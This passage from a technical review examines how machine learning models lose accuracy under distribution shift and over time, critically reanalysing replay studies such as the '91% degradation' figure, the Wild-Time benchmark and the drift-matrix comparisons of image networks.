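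Φ⁻¹(accuracy out-of-distribution) ≈ a Φ⁻¹(accuracy in-distribution) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point difference matters more. The constants a and b depend on the shift. Models with different designs, settings and amounts of training data generally fell on the same line.

The fit ranged from very close to loose. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a careful reproduction of it. For 162 models on FMoW, it was 0.984. iWildCam needed separate lines for pretrained models, with an R² of 0.881, and models trained from scratch, with an R² of only 0.536.

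Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which the inputs of each of two classes form a round cloud in d dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one a linear classifier uses, so this movement has little effect. The model gives a line with slope α/γ, and deviations from it shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

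With slope a = 0.7 and b = 0, a classifier that was 95% accurate before the shift is 88% accurate after it, and one that was 99% accurate is 95% accurate. The better classifier is still better after the shift, so the relation is useful for choosing a model, but both classifiers lose accuracy. Estimating how much accuracy a model will lose requires a and b, and finding those requires labeled data from the new setting.

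Some shifts don't follow the pattern:

- On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (guessing) to 95% at a new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation.
- Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs, as the simple model would predict.
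- ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without further training lay on a different line, where accuracy fell less.

A strong spurious correlation can even reverse the ranking of two classifiers. In the example with 298 red ellipses, a classifier that uses only color scores 99.3% before the shift and 33% after it. A classifier that labels 90% of shapes correctly regardless of color scores 90% both times.

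Additional training can also break the relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions on 400 million examples. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that as fine-tuning (further training on one task) continued, CLIP fit the training distribution better but gradually did worse on shifted images. A developer who picked the version with the highest in-distribution accuracy could therefore pick one that is less accurate after a shift than an earlier version.

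### Models trained on images from the web

It's also hard to say what is out-of-distribution for CLIP and similar models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and easily found images with the same blur, noise and other distortions as in ImageNet-C. High scores on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on similar images.

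*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) similarly argues that the standard collections of photographs, cartoons and sketches are too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because the models' training data already contained similar images. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested this by controlling which styles of image were in CLIP's training data. Training on more varied styles improved performance on an unfamiliar style, but not to the level of a model trained on similar images.

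Pretraining alone often isn't enough when web images resemble the task less closely. One of the datasets from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz contains wildlife camera pictures of ten kinds of animal, and their ordinary training reached 47.2% accuracy at new camera locations. In *Learn to Preserve and Diversify* (2024), CLIP scored 31.3% on such pictures without any training on the task, and 57.3% after careful fine-tuning on the other locations. The same fine-tuning lowered CLIP's score on PACS by 0.3 points. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP also did poorly on iWildCam and FMoW without training on the task, and that fine-tuning improved it substantially.

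General-purpose models that answer questions about images had similar trouble. Jeon and colleagues found that CLIP, GPT-4o and others did well on simple datasets even under a shift, but much worse on complex real-world ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about the best models now.

Li and colleagues invented six highly artificial distortions to produce images that web-trained models were unlikely to have seen. One replaces the tiles of an image with small pictures of similar color to form a mosaic. Another covers parts of the object with patches of other images, like stickers. Models have to sort the distorted images into 16 broad classes.

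The researchers then fine-tuned a large web-trained model on more than 336,000 images with these same distortions. We can therefore split the fall in accuracy into the part that fine-tuning recovers and the part that remains, as with the spam filter that received more hard messages. In the table, the fall is the drop from the model's 99.8% accuracy on undistorted images, and the gain is how much fine-tuning raised its accuracy on distorted ones.

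| Distortion | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Fall | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 75.2 | 67.4% | 42.8 |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 54.6 | 80.6% | 35.4 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 48.6 | 93.6% | 42.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 35.4 | 89.8% | 25.4 |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 30.0 | 96.8% | 27.0 |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2% | 11.6 | 97.8% | 9.6 |

Fine-tuning removed 90% of the loss for glitches, so nearly all of that loss came from the model's lack of experience with such images. For stickers, it removed only 57%. The rest may come from images where the stickers hide too much of the object, although better training might recover some of it.

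Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and did far better on the other three, though people beat every model on the most extreme vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead of models on distorted images. The models made different mistakes than people did, and probably used cues such as the background.

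### Shifts with a chosen size and no date

These experiments measure how much accuracy a model loses when a particular shift happens. Estimating the loss in deployment also requires knowing how often that shift happens. The network that *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* tested on Camelyon17 lost 18 and 29 points of accuracy at the two new hospitals. If a tenth of a company's images came from hospitals like these, and the rest from the original three, average accuracy would fall by only two or three points, but the benchmark doesn't help estimate that share.

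Researchers also choose the size of the shift, often to make a test informative. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard model could only guess. Wiles and colleagues made all combinations equally common in the test, so in the example with no blue training images, a third of the test images are blue. A classifier that guesses on blue shapes and gets the rest right scores 78% on that test, but it would score 99.3% in use if only one image in a hundred were blue.

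Some of the benchmark tasks may rarely come up in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would probably start by collecting labeled cartoons, and they suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more useful test.

Most of these benchmarks also have no time scale. In BREEDS, the change from poodles to Dalmatians has no duration, so a 30% loss doesn't give a rate of decline. FMoW has dates, but a single comparison between 2002–2013 and 2016–2018 can't show whether a decline was steady or sudden. Showing that requires a series of dated test sets, such as those in the Wild-Time benchmark.

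## Replays of history with forecasting and tabular models

A replay study trains a model on old dated records and tests it on later ones, to simulate deploying the model at the time. Researchers often use tabular data (rows and columns, such as sales records or insurance claims) because the later outcomes are already recorded. The best-known replay study, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), reports degradation in 91% of cases.

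Later papers cite this result for broad claims. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites it and one other study to support the claim that most clinical AI models lose substantial effectiveness within years of deployment. But the only medical data in the 2022 paper are waiting times at four outpatient facilities.

### The test behind the 91% figure

Vela and colleagues used 32 datasets:

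| Source | Datasets | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| US domestic airports | 15 | Flight departure delays |
| Companies in the S&P 500 share index | 11 | Next day's closing price |
| Outpatient facilities of one hospital | 4 | Delay before a patient's examination |
| Weather in Basel | 2 | Next day's temperature or humidity |

On each dataset they tested four types of model: ridge regression (a linear model), a random forest and gradient boosting (both of which combine many decision trees), and a neural network. That made 128 pairs of model and dataset. They kept to pairs that worked well at first, with predictions accounting for 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. They also left out datasets with gaps or sudden changes, to see whether models fail when nothing in the data would alarm their users.

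One simulated deployment works as follows:

1. Pick a launch date t₀ and a model age dT at random.
2. Train the model on the year of data that ends at t₀.
3. Measure its mean squared error (MSE) at launch and again dT days later.
4. Divide the later error by the error at launch:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

The researchers ran 20,000 of these simulations and plotted the median, 25th percentile and 75th percentile of the ratio against the model's age. A ratio of 1 means no change. If a model accounts for 80% of the variation at launch, a ratio of 2 means it now accounts for 60%, provided the outcome varies as much as before.

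The charts show several patterns. In the gradual pattern, the ratio rises no faster than a straight line and sometimes falls back. In the explosive pattern, a model performs well for a long time and then fails abruptly. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year before its error shot up. In other cases the median hardly moves while the gap between the best and worst deployments widens, which an operator who watches only the average would miss. Some errors cluster around a few separate values, and the researchers compare these clusters to the attractors of chaos theory.

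In the seasonal pattern, the ratio rose and fell each year, even for airports and hospital waits, where the raw data showed no obvious seasons. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher seasonal peaks than one trained on a full year, so missing seasons in the training data partly explain the pattern.

Seasons can also produce this pattern, even when no model is out of date. Suppose the MSE for flight delays is always twice as high in winter as in summer. After six months, a model launched in summer has a ratio of 2 and one launched in winter has a ratio of ½. After a year, both are back at 1. The spread of ratios on a chart of all launches would widen and narrow every year.

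### What counts as degradation?

Vela and colleagues give no rule for deciding which of the 128 pairs belong to the 91%, a share that corresponds to 116 or 117 pairs. It is therefore unclear whether a median ratio of 1.05 after three years would count. The only threshold in the paper is a ratio of 2, which they use later to chart how long models stay accurate on two sample datasets.

The paper's figure of "gradual degradation patterns" includes a hospital model and a weather model whose errors, according to the text, stayed almost the same for several years. If these two are among the 91%, that percentage includes models that most people would call stable. The paper also gives no breakdown by pattern, source or type of model, so readers can't tell whether most of the pairs got slightly worse or failed completely.

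The sample also has limited variety, because 26 of the 32 datasets, which supply 81% of the pairs, cover airports or share prices. Flights at different airports share airlines and storms, and large American companies share a stock market. If one cause aged all the flight models and another aged all the share-price models, those two causes could account for 104 of the 116 or 117 pairs. The study is better read as four case studies than as an estimate of how often machine learning models degrade.

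### Is aging separate from drift?

Vela and colleagues conclude that model aging is separate from drift in the data, which can trigger aging but not fully explain it. One of their arguments is that launching models at random dates reduces the influence of drift over the whole period. Random dates keep a single unusual winter from shaping the whole curve, but they don't remove the drift between launch and test. If a share price rises by 10% a year, it will be about 21% higher two years after a model's launch, whatever the launch date.

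Even steady growth can make some types of model much less accurate. Suppose a share trades between $80 and $100 during the training year. A random forest predicts by averaging answers from its training data, so it can never predict more than $100. If the price later reaches $130, the forest is wrong by at least $30. If its typical error was $3 at launch, its MSE is now at least 100 times as high. Gradient boosting has a similar problem, because its output stops changing once the inputs leave the training range. A linear model that has learned that tomorrow's price will be close to today's keeps working as before.

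In this example, the relation between today's price and tomorrow's hasn't changed, so this is covariate shift without overlap, and retraining on recent prices would help. The paper doesn't report how many of its failures were of this kind, but the caption to its explosive examples describes the data as having "very moderate and predictable growth", and one would expect such failures in data like that.

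In other cases retraining would not help. If a share doubles in price and its daily percentage changes stay the same size, errors in dollars double and the MSE quadruples, even for a model trained the day before. The ratio measures deterioration, but measuring the adaptation gain requires a newly trained model for comparison.

The best evidence for Vela and colleagues' view comes from comparing two models on the same dataset, with the same choices of training and test data. Ridge regression stayed accurate, while the neural network failed after a year. If the later data had just been harder to predict, ridge regression should have got worse too. So the failure depended on the network, and an operator could not have used a measure of drift in the data to tell which model needed retraining. Vela and colleagues add that the length of the training period, the model's settings and even the random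 seed can change how a model ages.

That finding is useful, but it doesn't mean that aging is independent of drift. The network hadn't changed, so later cases must have differed from its training data in some way that affected its performance but not that of ridge regression.

### A thesis with a stated threshold

Víquez Segura (2023), in *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift*, a master's thesis at the University of Padua, repeated the test with an explicit definition of degradation. The models predicted weekly avocado sales in the United States or daily taxi demand in New York. Víquez Segura trained each model on a year of data and followed only those with an average error below 10% over the next 12 weeks (90 days for taxis). A later prediction counted as degraded if its error exceeded 15%.

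| Data and model | Models good at launch | Later predictions off by more than 15% | Models counted as degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocados, gradient boosting | 2,684 of 3,000 | 11.7% | 91.4% |
| Avocados, linear | 2,423 of 3,000 | 14.6% | 100% |
| Avocados, random forest | 2,675 of 3,000 | 11.4% | 93.2% |
| Avocados, neural network | 2,045 of 3,000 | 16.0% | 99.4% |
| Taxis, gradient boosting | 1,129 of 1,500 | 22.9% | 100% |
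| Taxis, linear | 170 of 1,500 | 48.5% | 100% |
| Taxis, random forest | 1,007 of 1,500 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Taxis, neural network | 0 of 1,500 | – | – |

The first row happens to reproduce the famous 91%, yet 88% of those models' predictions were within the limit. Both figures can be high because a model counts as degraded after only a few bad predictions (five or more in this row). If a model never got worse but had a bad week one time in ten, it would have a 98% chance of at least five bad weeks over two years, so nearly every such model would count as degraded.

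The avocado counts also contradict the stated design. Each model was supposed to make predictions for 24 weeks. If 11.7% of those weeks were bad, the average model had 2.8 bad weeks, so 91.4% of the models can't have had five or more. Either the models made predictions for longer than the thesis states, or one of the figures is wrong.

Choosing models by their first test probably exaggerates the decline as well. Only 170 of the linear taxi models passed, and nearly half of their later predictions were off by more than 15%. Some of these models may have passed because their 90 test days happened to be easy to predict.

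The charts of error against age are more informative than the counts. On the avocado data, gradient boosting was steady for about 50 weeks and then got slightly worse. The linear model's median error stayed below 10% for 40 weeks and then climbed towards 20%. The neural network's errors varied widely from the start but showed no clear trend. On the taxi data, gradient boosting did well for a year, and then its errors became much more variable. These results support the view that different models age differently on the same data, and several of the curves show real deterioration.

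Víquez Segura also retrained the models twice, at 12-week intervals for avocados and 90-day intervals for taxis. Retraining clearly improved the linear avocado model, but the second update gave the random forest its highest errors on avocados and made the linear taxi model worse. Víquez Segura concludes that retraining tends to help, which seems to overstate these results. Each updated model was also tested on a later period than the one before it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the adaptation gain.

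A further experiment used a second model to estimate the first one's errors without access to the outcomes. On the taxi data, it flagged at least 92% of the bad predictions but also about two thirds of the good ones. On the avocado data, it flagged at most 22% of the bad predictions.

### When error falls with time

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) assembled eight tabular datasets from industry, including ones on loan defaults, house prices and delivery times. For several of them, they plotted a neural network's errors over the test period. As a rough indicator of shift, they also plotted how much several copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, disagreed with each other.

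On the insurance and housing data, the disagreement and the error rose together. On a dataset of restaurant cooking times, the error rose at particular times of day. On the loan data, however, performance appeared to improve as the data shifted. Rubachev and colleagues explain that outcomes can become less noisy, which makes them easier to predict, and that a model trained on data from the later period would have done better still. The hospital admission model described earlier behaved this way. The researchers didn't test a newer model on the loan data, so the size of the adaptation gain there is unknown.

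They also compared two ways of splitting each dataset. In one, all the test rows come after the training rows. In the other, they shuffled the rows first, so the training data include the test period. Models generally scored worse on the later rows, and gradient boosting lost some of its lead over neural networks. Part of the difference may be because shuffling puts near neighbors of the test rows, from the same day, in the training data, which makes the test rows easier to predict. Using a shuffled test score as the launch score therefore tends to exaggerate how much the model deteriorates afterwards.

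As a simple remedy, the researchers refitted the last layer of a neural network on the most recent fifth of the training data, but the refitted network did no better than the original.

Most standard tabular benchmarks can't be used for replays. Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 commonly used datasets and found that 53 had no serious flaws and might contain drift over time, but only 15 came with the dates needed to check.

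### Counting the tasks where a newer model does better

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, come closest to measuring how common harmful shift is. They used records of over 1.6 million patients, mostly from Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and chose 242 outcomes, such as a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, an abnormal blood test or a colonoscopy. They treated each outcome in each year from 2015 to 2020 as a possible task and included 1,010 of these tasks in the study. Logistic regression models predicted whether the outcome would occur in the next three months.

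They tested each task for adaptation gain by training one model on the previous year's data and one on the current year's, then evaluating both on current data. They counted a task as shifted if the newer model's AUROC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

Only 98 tasks (9.7%) met this standard, and 62 of them were in 2020, when the pandemic changed how people used medical care. That year had at most 242 tasks, one for each outcome, so at least a quarter of them shifted. In the earlier years, the share was below 5%.

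Ji and colleagues also ran the more usual test, which compares the old model's AUROC in the current year with its AUROC the year before. The two tests often disagreed:

| | Newer model clearly better | Newer model not clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Old model clearly worse than the year before | 37 | 35 |
| Old model not clearly worse | 61 | 877 |

A hospital that retrained a model whenever its AUROC fell would have retrained 72 times. About half of those retrainings would have had no clear benefit, and the hospital would still have missed 61 of the 98 cases where a newer model was better. For colonoscopies in 2020, the old model's AUROC rose, but a model trained on 2020 data beat it by a wide margin.

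By the usual test, 7% of these tasks showed deterioration, compared with 91% in the study by Vela and colleagues. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the insurance models were only a year old and their AUROC would not change under a pure label shift. But the insurance study covers far more outcomes, states its criterion and accounts for chance, so it is a better guide to how often a one-year-old model of this kind needs replacing.

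It also reports that 93.0% of tasks had some group of patients for whom the newer model was better. This may largely reflect ordinary differences between any two fitted models, because the method searches for such groups automatically and may use the outcome itself to define them, which makes them easy to find. For example, a group could combine the sick patients to whom the new model gives a higher score than the old one with the healthy patients to whom it gives a lower score. The new model will do better in this group even if nothing has changed between the two years, and a group that favors the old model could be built in the same way.

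### What had changed in the insurance data

Some of the shifts had little to do with patients' health. Laboratories estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and between 2017 and 2018 many of them switched from one formula to another. The database recorded each formula's results as a separate outcome. If the 2017 model correctly predicted a low result for a patient, but the laboratory had filed that result under the new formula, the prediction counted as wrong. Until then, poor kidney function had gone together with a low result under the old formula, so this is a small, practical case of concept splintering. Ji and colleagues fixed the problem without new training data by merging the six related outcomes into one. The 2017 and 2018 models then did equally well on 2018 data, with an AUROC of about 0.91.

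Other cases look like real concept drift. In 2019, the share of heart failure patients who received an inpatient consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, while the share among all patients fell only from 0.52% to 0.35%. The researchers link this to a change in coverage by Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. A model trained in 2018 would have kept treating heart failure as a strong sign of an upcoming consultation.

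*Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) states that shifts over time in tabular data are mostly changes in P(Y | X). The insurance study only partly supports this. Ji and colleagues suspect that most of the 2020 cases share a cause, a change in the inputs, because patients made fewer office visits and had fewer routine tests, which left less complete records of the same illnesses.

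### Replays from 2025 and 2026

The mildest results come from retail. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) replayed a year of sales with ten types of model on two collections: 28,298 daily series from Walmart stores and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Each model learned from all the series in a collection at once. Some versions retrained every week, others at longer intervals, and one never retrained during the year. All versions forecast the same year, so differences between them show the adaptation gain directly.

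Skipping retraining for the whole year raised the forecast error by less than 5% for every model except CatBoost, a gradient boosting model. On the weekly data, retraining less often made the forecasts slightly more accurate. Zanotti attributes this to stable demand without strong trends. The inputs probably matter too, because many of these models receive recent sales as an input and so have current information even when their parameters are a year old.

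On the Walmart data, though, every model's forecasts of the likely range of sales got worse as the time between updates grew. A shop that uses such ranges to decide how much spare stock to hold has more reason to retrain than one that needs only a single best guess. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), examined how much forecasts change from one update to the next. Retraining less often did not make them less stable, and for some series the best choice was not to retrain at all.

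Two benchmarks from 2026 cover more kinds of data but don't measure how a model's accuracy changes over time. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 tabular datasets and tests them on later data when the application requires it. For example, an investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can test a model on a random sample of them, but a bank that wants to block new fraud has to test on later ones. The benchmark includes tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and take the user's training data as input when making predictions. These models did worse than older methods on the time-ordered datasets overall, mainly because those datasets tend to be large. Time order made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for size. Because the benchmark only ranks models, they could all have lost accuracy without the ranking changing.

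*Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (2026) divides 12 prediction tasks into successive time windows. The outcomes shifted by very different amounts across tasks, most visibly in those built from one database. A single average rate of decline for all tabular models would hide such differences.

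## Replays of history with image and text classifiers

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a set of replay tests for neural networks that classify images, text or medical records. Its six tasks come from five datasets. For each task, the researchers trained a network in the ordinary way on the earlier years, then compared its score on later years with its score on held-out examples from the training years. To see how much newer data would help, they also trained a network on examples from all years and tested it on the later years.

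| Task | Training years; test years | Score on training years | Score on later years | Score on later years after training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school portraits | 1930–1970; 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2012; 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013; 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2013; 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
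| News category from headline | 2012–2015; 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Subject of a research paper from its title | 2007–2016; 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

The scores are accuracy in percent, except for deaths, where they are AUROC times 100. On average, the networks scored 11.5 points, or about 15%, lower on later years than on the training years. The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, which is more than these figures support.

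On five of the six tasks, training on all years recovered roughly 80% or more of the lost performance, so most of the drop came from outdated networks. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the mixed training data included some test examples. On the sixth task, predicting hospital readmission, training on all years made the predictions worse. Yao and colleagues conclude that harder examples did not cause the drops, but their result on this task doesn't support that.

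None of the 12 other training methods the researchers tried was consistently better than ordinary training. Training on the years in chronological order raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%.

### How the tasks were chosen

All six tasks show a drop because Yao and colleagues made a substantial drop a condition for including a dataset. They left out a weather dataset, for example, because a network predicting the level of precipitation was 46.1% accurate on later months, close to the 47.6% it reached after training on all months. They also left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, because its drop was sudden and they wanted gradual ones.

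They chose the dates in a similar way. For each dataset, they tried a range of dates for splitting the training years from the test years and kept the one that gave the largest drop.

These choices suit a benchmark for comparing remedies, since a remedy has nothing to fix if performance doesn't fall. But they mean that the benchmark, like the 91% figure for tabular and forecasting models, doesn't measure how often classifiers deteriorate. Studies that reuse its datasets have the same limitation. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) uses four of the datasets, and two other studies discussed below use the school portraits, known as Yearbook.

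### Text models that did not get worse

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, did not require a drop. They chose four English tasks in which the correct answer doesn't depend on the date:

- finding the names of people, places and organizations in tweets from 2014 to 2019
- restoring capital letters in *New York Times* sentences from 1987 to 2004
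- telling positive from negative Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2018
- identifying the section of *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2004

They divided each dataset into six periods of equal size, trained a model on each period except the last, and tested it on every later period. Let M(i, j) be the score on period j of a model trained on period i. They summarize the results with two averages:

deterioration score = average of M(i, j) − M(i, i+1), for all j > i + 1

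adaptation score = average of M(i, j) − M(1, j), for all i > 1 and j > i

The first compares a fixed model's later scores with its score in the first period after training. A negative value means models got worse. The second measures the adaptation gain by comparing newer models with the oldest one on the same test data.

For example, a classifier trained on reviews from 2001–2003 scored 69.9 on reviews from the next three years and 73.9 on those from 2016–2018, which adds 4.0 to the deterioration score. A classifier trained on reviews from 2013–2015 scored 78.9 on the 2016–2018 reviews, which adds 5.0 to the adaptation score. Replacing the old classifier would therefore have helped even though its score had improved.

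The table compares three kinds of model. The first starts with random numbers for each word and learns only from the task's training data. The second starts with GloVe, a set of word representations learned from web text and released in 2014. The third is RoBERTa, a large network from 2019 pretrained on books, news and web pages. Scores are in F1 points, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the items it should and raises few false alarms. A dagger marks statistically significant results.

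| Task | Random start: deterioration, adaptation | GloVe: deterioration, adaptation | RoBERTa: deterioration, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | −6.6†, 6.4† | −1.3, 4.1† | +3.2, 1.4† |
| Capital letters | −1.5†, 0.7 | −0.6†, 0.3 | −1.1, 0.4† |
| Reviews | −0.2, 9.0† | +0.8, 10.3† | +2.5†, 2.5† |
| News sections | −5.7†, 16.7† | −2.7†, 7.9† | −3.7†, 5.8† |

The models without pretraining got significantly worse on three of the four tasks. RoBERTa got significantly worse on only one, and on reviews it improved significantly over time. Newer training data helped in every case, though the gain on the capital letters task was under one point. Agarwal and Nenkova suggest that pretraining gives a model background knowledge missing from the task's own data, so the model depends less on those data.

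RoBERTa's improvement on tweets comes entirely from the 2019 test results. Its scores were between 67 and 73 for every test year up to 2018, then rose to about 78 to 80 in 2019, whichever year it had been trained on. Without the 2019 results, the deterioration score would be −0.5 instead of +3.2. A study that tested only on 2019 would have found a large improvement with age, so Agarwal and Nenkova recommend testing on every available period.

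A result without a dagger is also weak evidence that a model was stable. Each significance test uses only ten differences, and these overlap because they come from the same five models. For example, RoBERTa's oldest version fell from 97.5 to 94.4 on capital letters, which more than doubled its distance from a perfect score, but the deterioration score was not significant. The newest version reached 95.6 on the same final period, so retraining recovered 1.2 of the 3.1 lost points.

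### Pretraining on text from the future

RoBERTa was pretrained on text from as late as 2019, including writing from all of the test periods. A newspaper that built a classifier in 1990 could not have used such a model. The experiment isn't a faithful replay in this respect, and it may make pretrained models look more durable than they would be in use.

Agarwal and Nenkova think this matters little. GloVe came out before most of the tweets were written, but it did not deteriorate significantly on them. On news sections, RoBERTa deteriorated even though it had seen text from the test years. This evidence is reasonable but limited, and they say a clean test would need models pretrained on text from known dates. Such models now exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions 12 small English models, each trained from scratch on text published before a cutoff year between 2011 and 2022.

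The choice of tasks also limits how far the result generalizes. Little concept drift can occur if the correct answer never depends on the date. Agarwal and Nenkova expect models to deteriorate on tasks such as answering questions about who runs a company.

### Updating without new labels

In the same experiments, switching to a newer pretrained model helped more on tweets than using newer labels, and about equally on news sections. On the 2019 tweets, the GloVe model scored 54.1 with labels from 2014 and 63.0 with labels from 2018, while RoBERTa scored 77.8 with the 2014 labels. On news sections, GloVe scored 78.1 with the newest labels and RoBERTa scored 78.2 with the oldest.

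Agarwal and Nenkova also tested self-labeling, in which a model trained on old human-labeled data labels the new data, and a second model learns from both sets. For RoBERTa, this gave adaptation scores of 1.8 on tweets, 1.4 on reviews and 1.0 on news sections, compared with 1.4, 2.5 and 5.8 with new human labels.

On tweets, human labels gave better results than self-labeling when they were available for both periods. Self-labeling appeared to do better when the self-labeled models were trained on two periods of data and the others on only one. The method also depends on the old model's answers still being mostly right. If users had changed their minds about what counts as spam, a new filter trained on the old filter's labels would be trained on the old definition.

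A second method, further pretraining on unlabeled text from the new period, was less reliable. It helped the slightly older BERT on tweets and reviews but made RoBERTa worse on tweets. According to *Wieszcz-XIX*, further pretraining recovered only part of the loss across eight tasks in a related study, *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021).

*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* keeps the test period fixed and varies the training period, so differences in the difficulty of the test data can't affect the comparison. Agarwal and Nenkova object that this design can't show whether a model deteriorates. Both points are correct, since the design measures the adaptation gain rather than deterioration.

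Text classifiers can also lose accuracy much faster than in these experiments. Within a year, the Stack Exchange classifier described earlier was doing worse than guessing. *From Competition to Collaboration* also tested a version retrained every quarter. Its AUROC was much steadier and jumped after each update, so the original classifier declined largely because its training was outdated, not only because the questions got harder.

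### Drift matrices

Holzinger and Colletti asked whether some types of neural network age better than others. They divided each of three datasets into periods and trained a model on all data up to each period. Then they tested every model on every period and arranged the results in a table, which they call a drift matrix. With M(i, j) now standing for the score on period j of a model trained on everything up to period i, they calculate

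launch score = average of M(i, i)

later score = average of M(i, j), for all j > i

decay = launch score − later score

For measures of error, where lower is better, they reverse the subtraction.

The Yearbook data cover 104 years between 1905 and 2013. The researchers compared 21 networks, and the table shows seven. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) treats a picture as a list of pixel values. A convolutional network (CNN) detects small patterns anywhere in the picture, and a ResNet is a CNN with shortcuts between layers. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and learns how they relate. "Frozen" networks were pretrained on other images, and the researchers trained only a final layer on the portraits.

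Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on this task, so the last column shows how much of each network's lead over guessing disappeared.

| Network | Launch accuracy | Later accuracy | Decay (points) | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large CNN | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Medium CNN | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 | 33% |
| Large ResNet | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt (frozen) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
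| Small MLP | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| Large vision transformer | 68.3% | 60.3% | 8.0 | 44% |
| DINOv3 (frozen) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti attribute the decay to the features each network learns. A CNN finds sharp, local details that separate male from female portraits in the training years, but these details change with hairstyles, clothing and image quality. The MLP uses coarser cues from the whole picture. When they checked which pixels most affected the answers, a CNN trained up to 1970 relied mainly on the area around the eyes, while the MLP's sensitivity was spread over the whole frame. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish the cause, and that network size may matter too, since the smallest CNN decayed less than the larger ones.

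### Should anyone choose the slower decline?

Holzinger and Colletti advise developers to consider the expected time between retrainings when they choose a network, because the one with the best launch score is often the least robust afterwards. This is true on Yearbook if "robust" means losing few points. The large CNN lost 13.7 points and the small MLP lost 7.1, but the CNN was still right more often on later years (79% of the time, compared with 62% for the MLP), so it is the better choice for someone who needs correct answers.

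Launch accuracy predicted later accuracy very well. Of the 21 networks, the top 14 at launch were also the top 14 later, in the same order. This is what one would expect from the relation that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy before and after a shift. The small MLP also looks stable partly because it started low, since a network that is 69% accurate can lose only 19 points before it is guessing. It lost a slightly larger share of its lead over chance than the large CNN did.

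The decay figures are probably too high. The launch score counts every model once, but the later score counts a model once for each later year, so the earliest models, which had the least training data, count most. Suppose there are three periods, and the models trained up to each of them score 60%, 80% and 100% on every period, so no model gets worse. The launch score is 80%. The later score averages two results of 60% and one of 80%, which gives 67%, so the calculated decay is 13 points.

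The same problem affects the paper's charts of accuracy against a model's age, in which every network's accuracy ends up close to chance. Only the earliest models can be tested after a gap of 100 years, and those trained on portraits from 1905 alone were already close to chance on portraits from that year.

The change in accuracy depended on the launch year. CNNs trained on portraits up to 1944 averaged 80.3% on later years, 16.7 points below their accuracy on portraits from 1944. Frozen networks averaged 67.2%, a loss of 21.4 points, contrary to the general finding that they decline more gently. With training data up to 1978, 18 of the 21 networks did better on later years than on 1978, and the CNNs gained 5.3 points on average. Portraits from the late 1970s were apparently harder to classify than later ones.

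Wild-Time's large drop on the same portraits therefore depends heavily on its choice of 1970 as the last training year.

### Reviews and research papers

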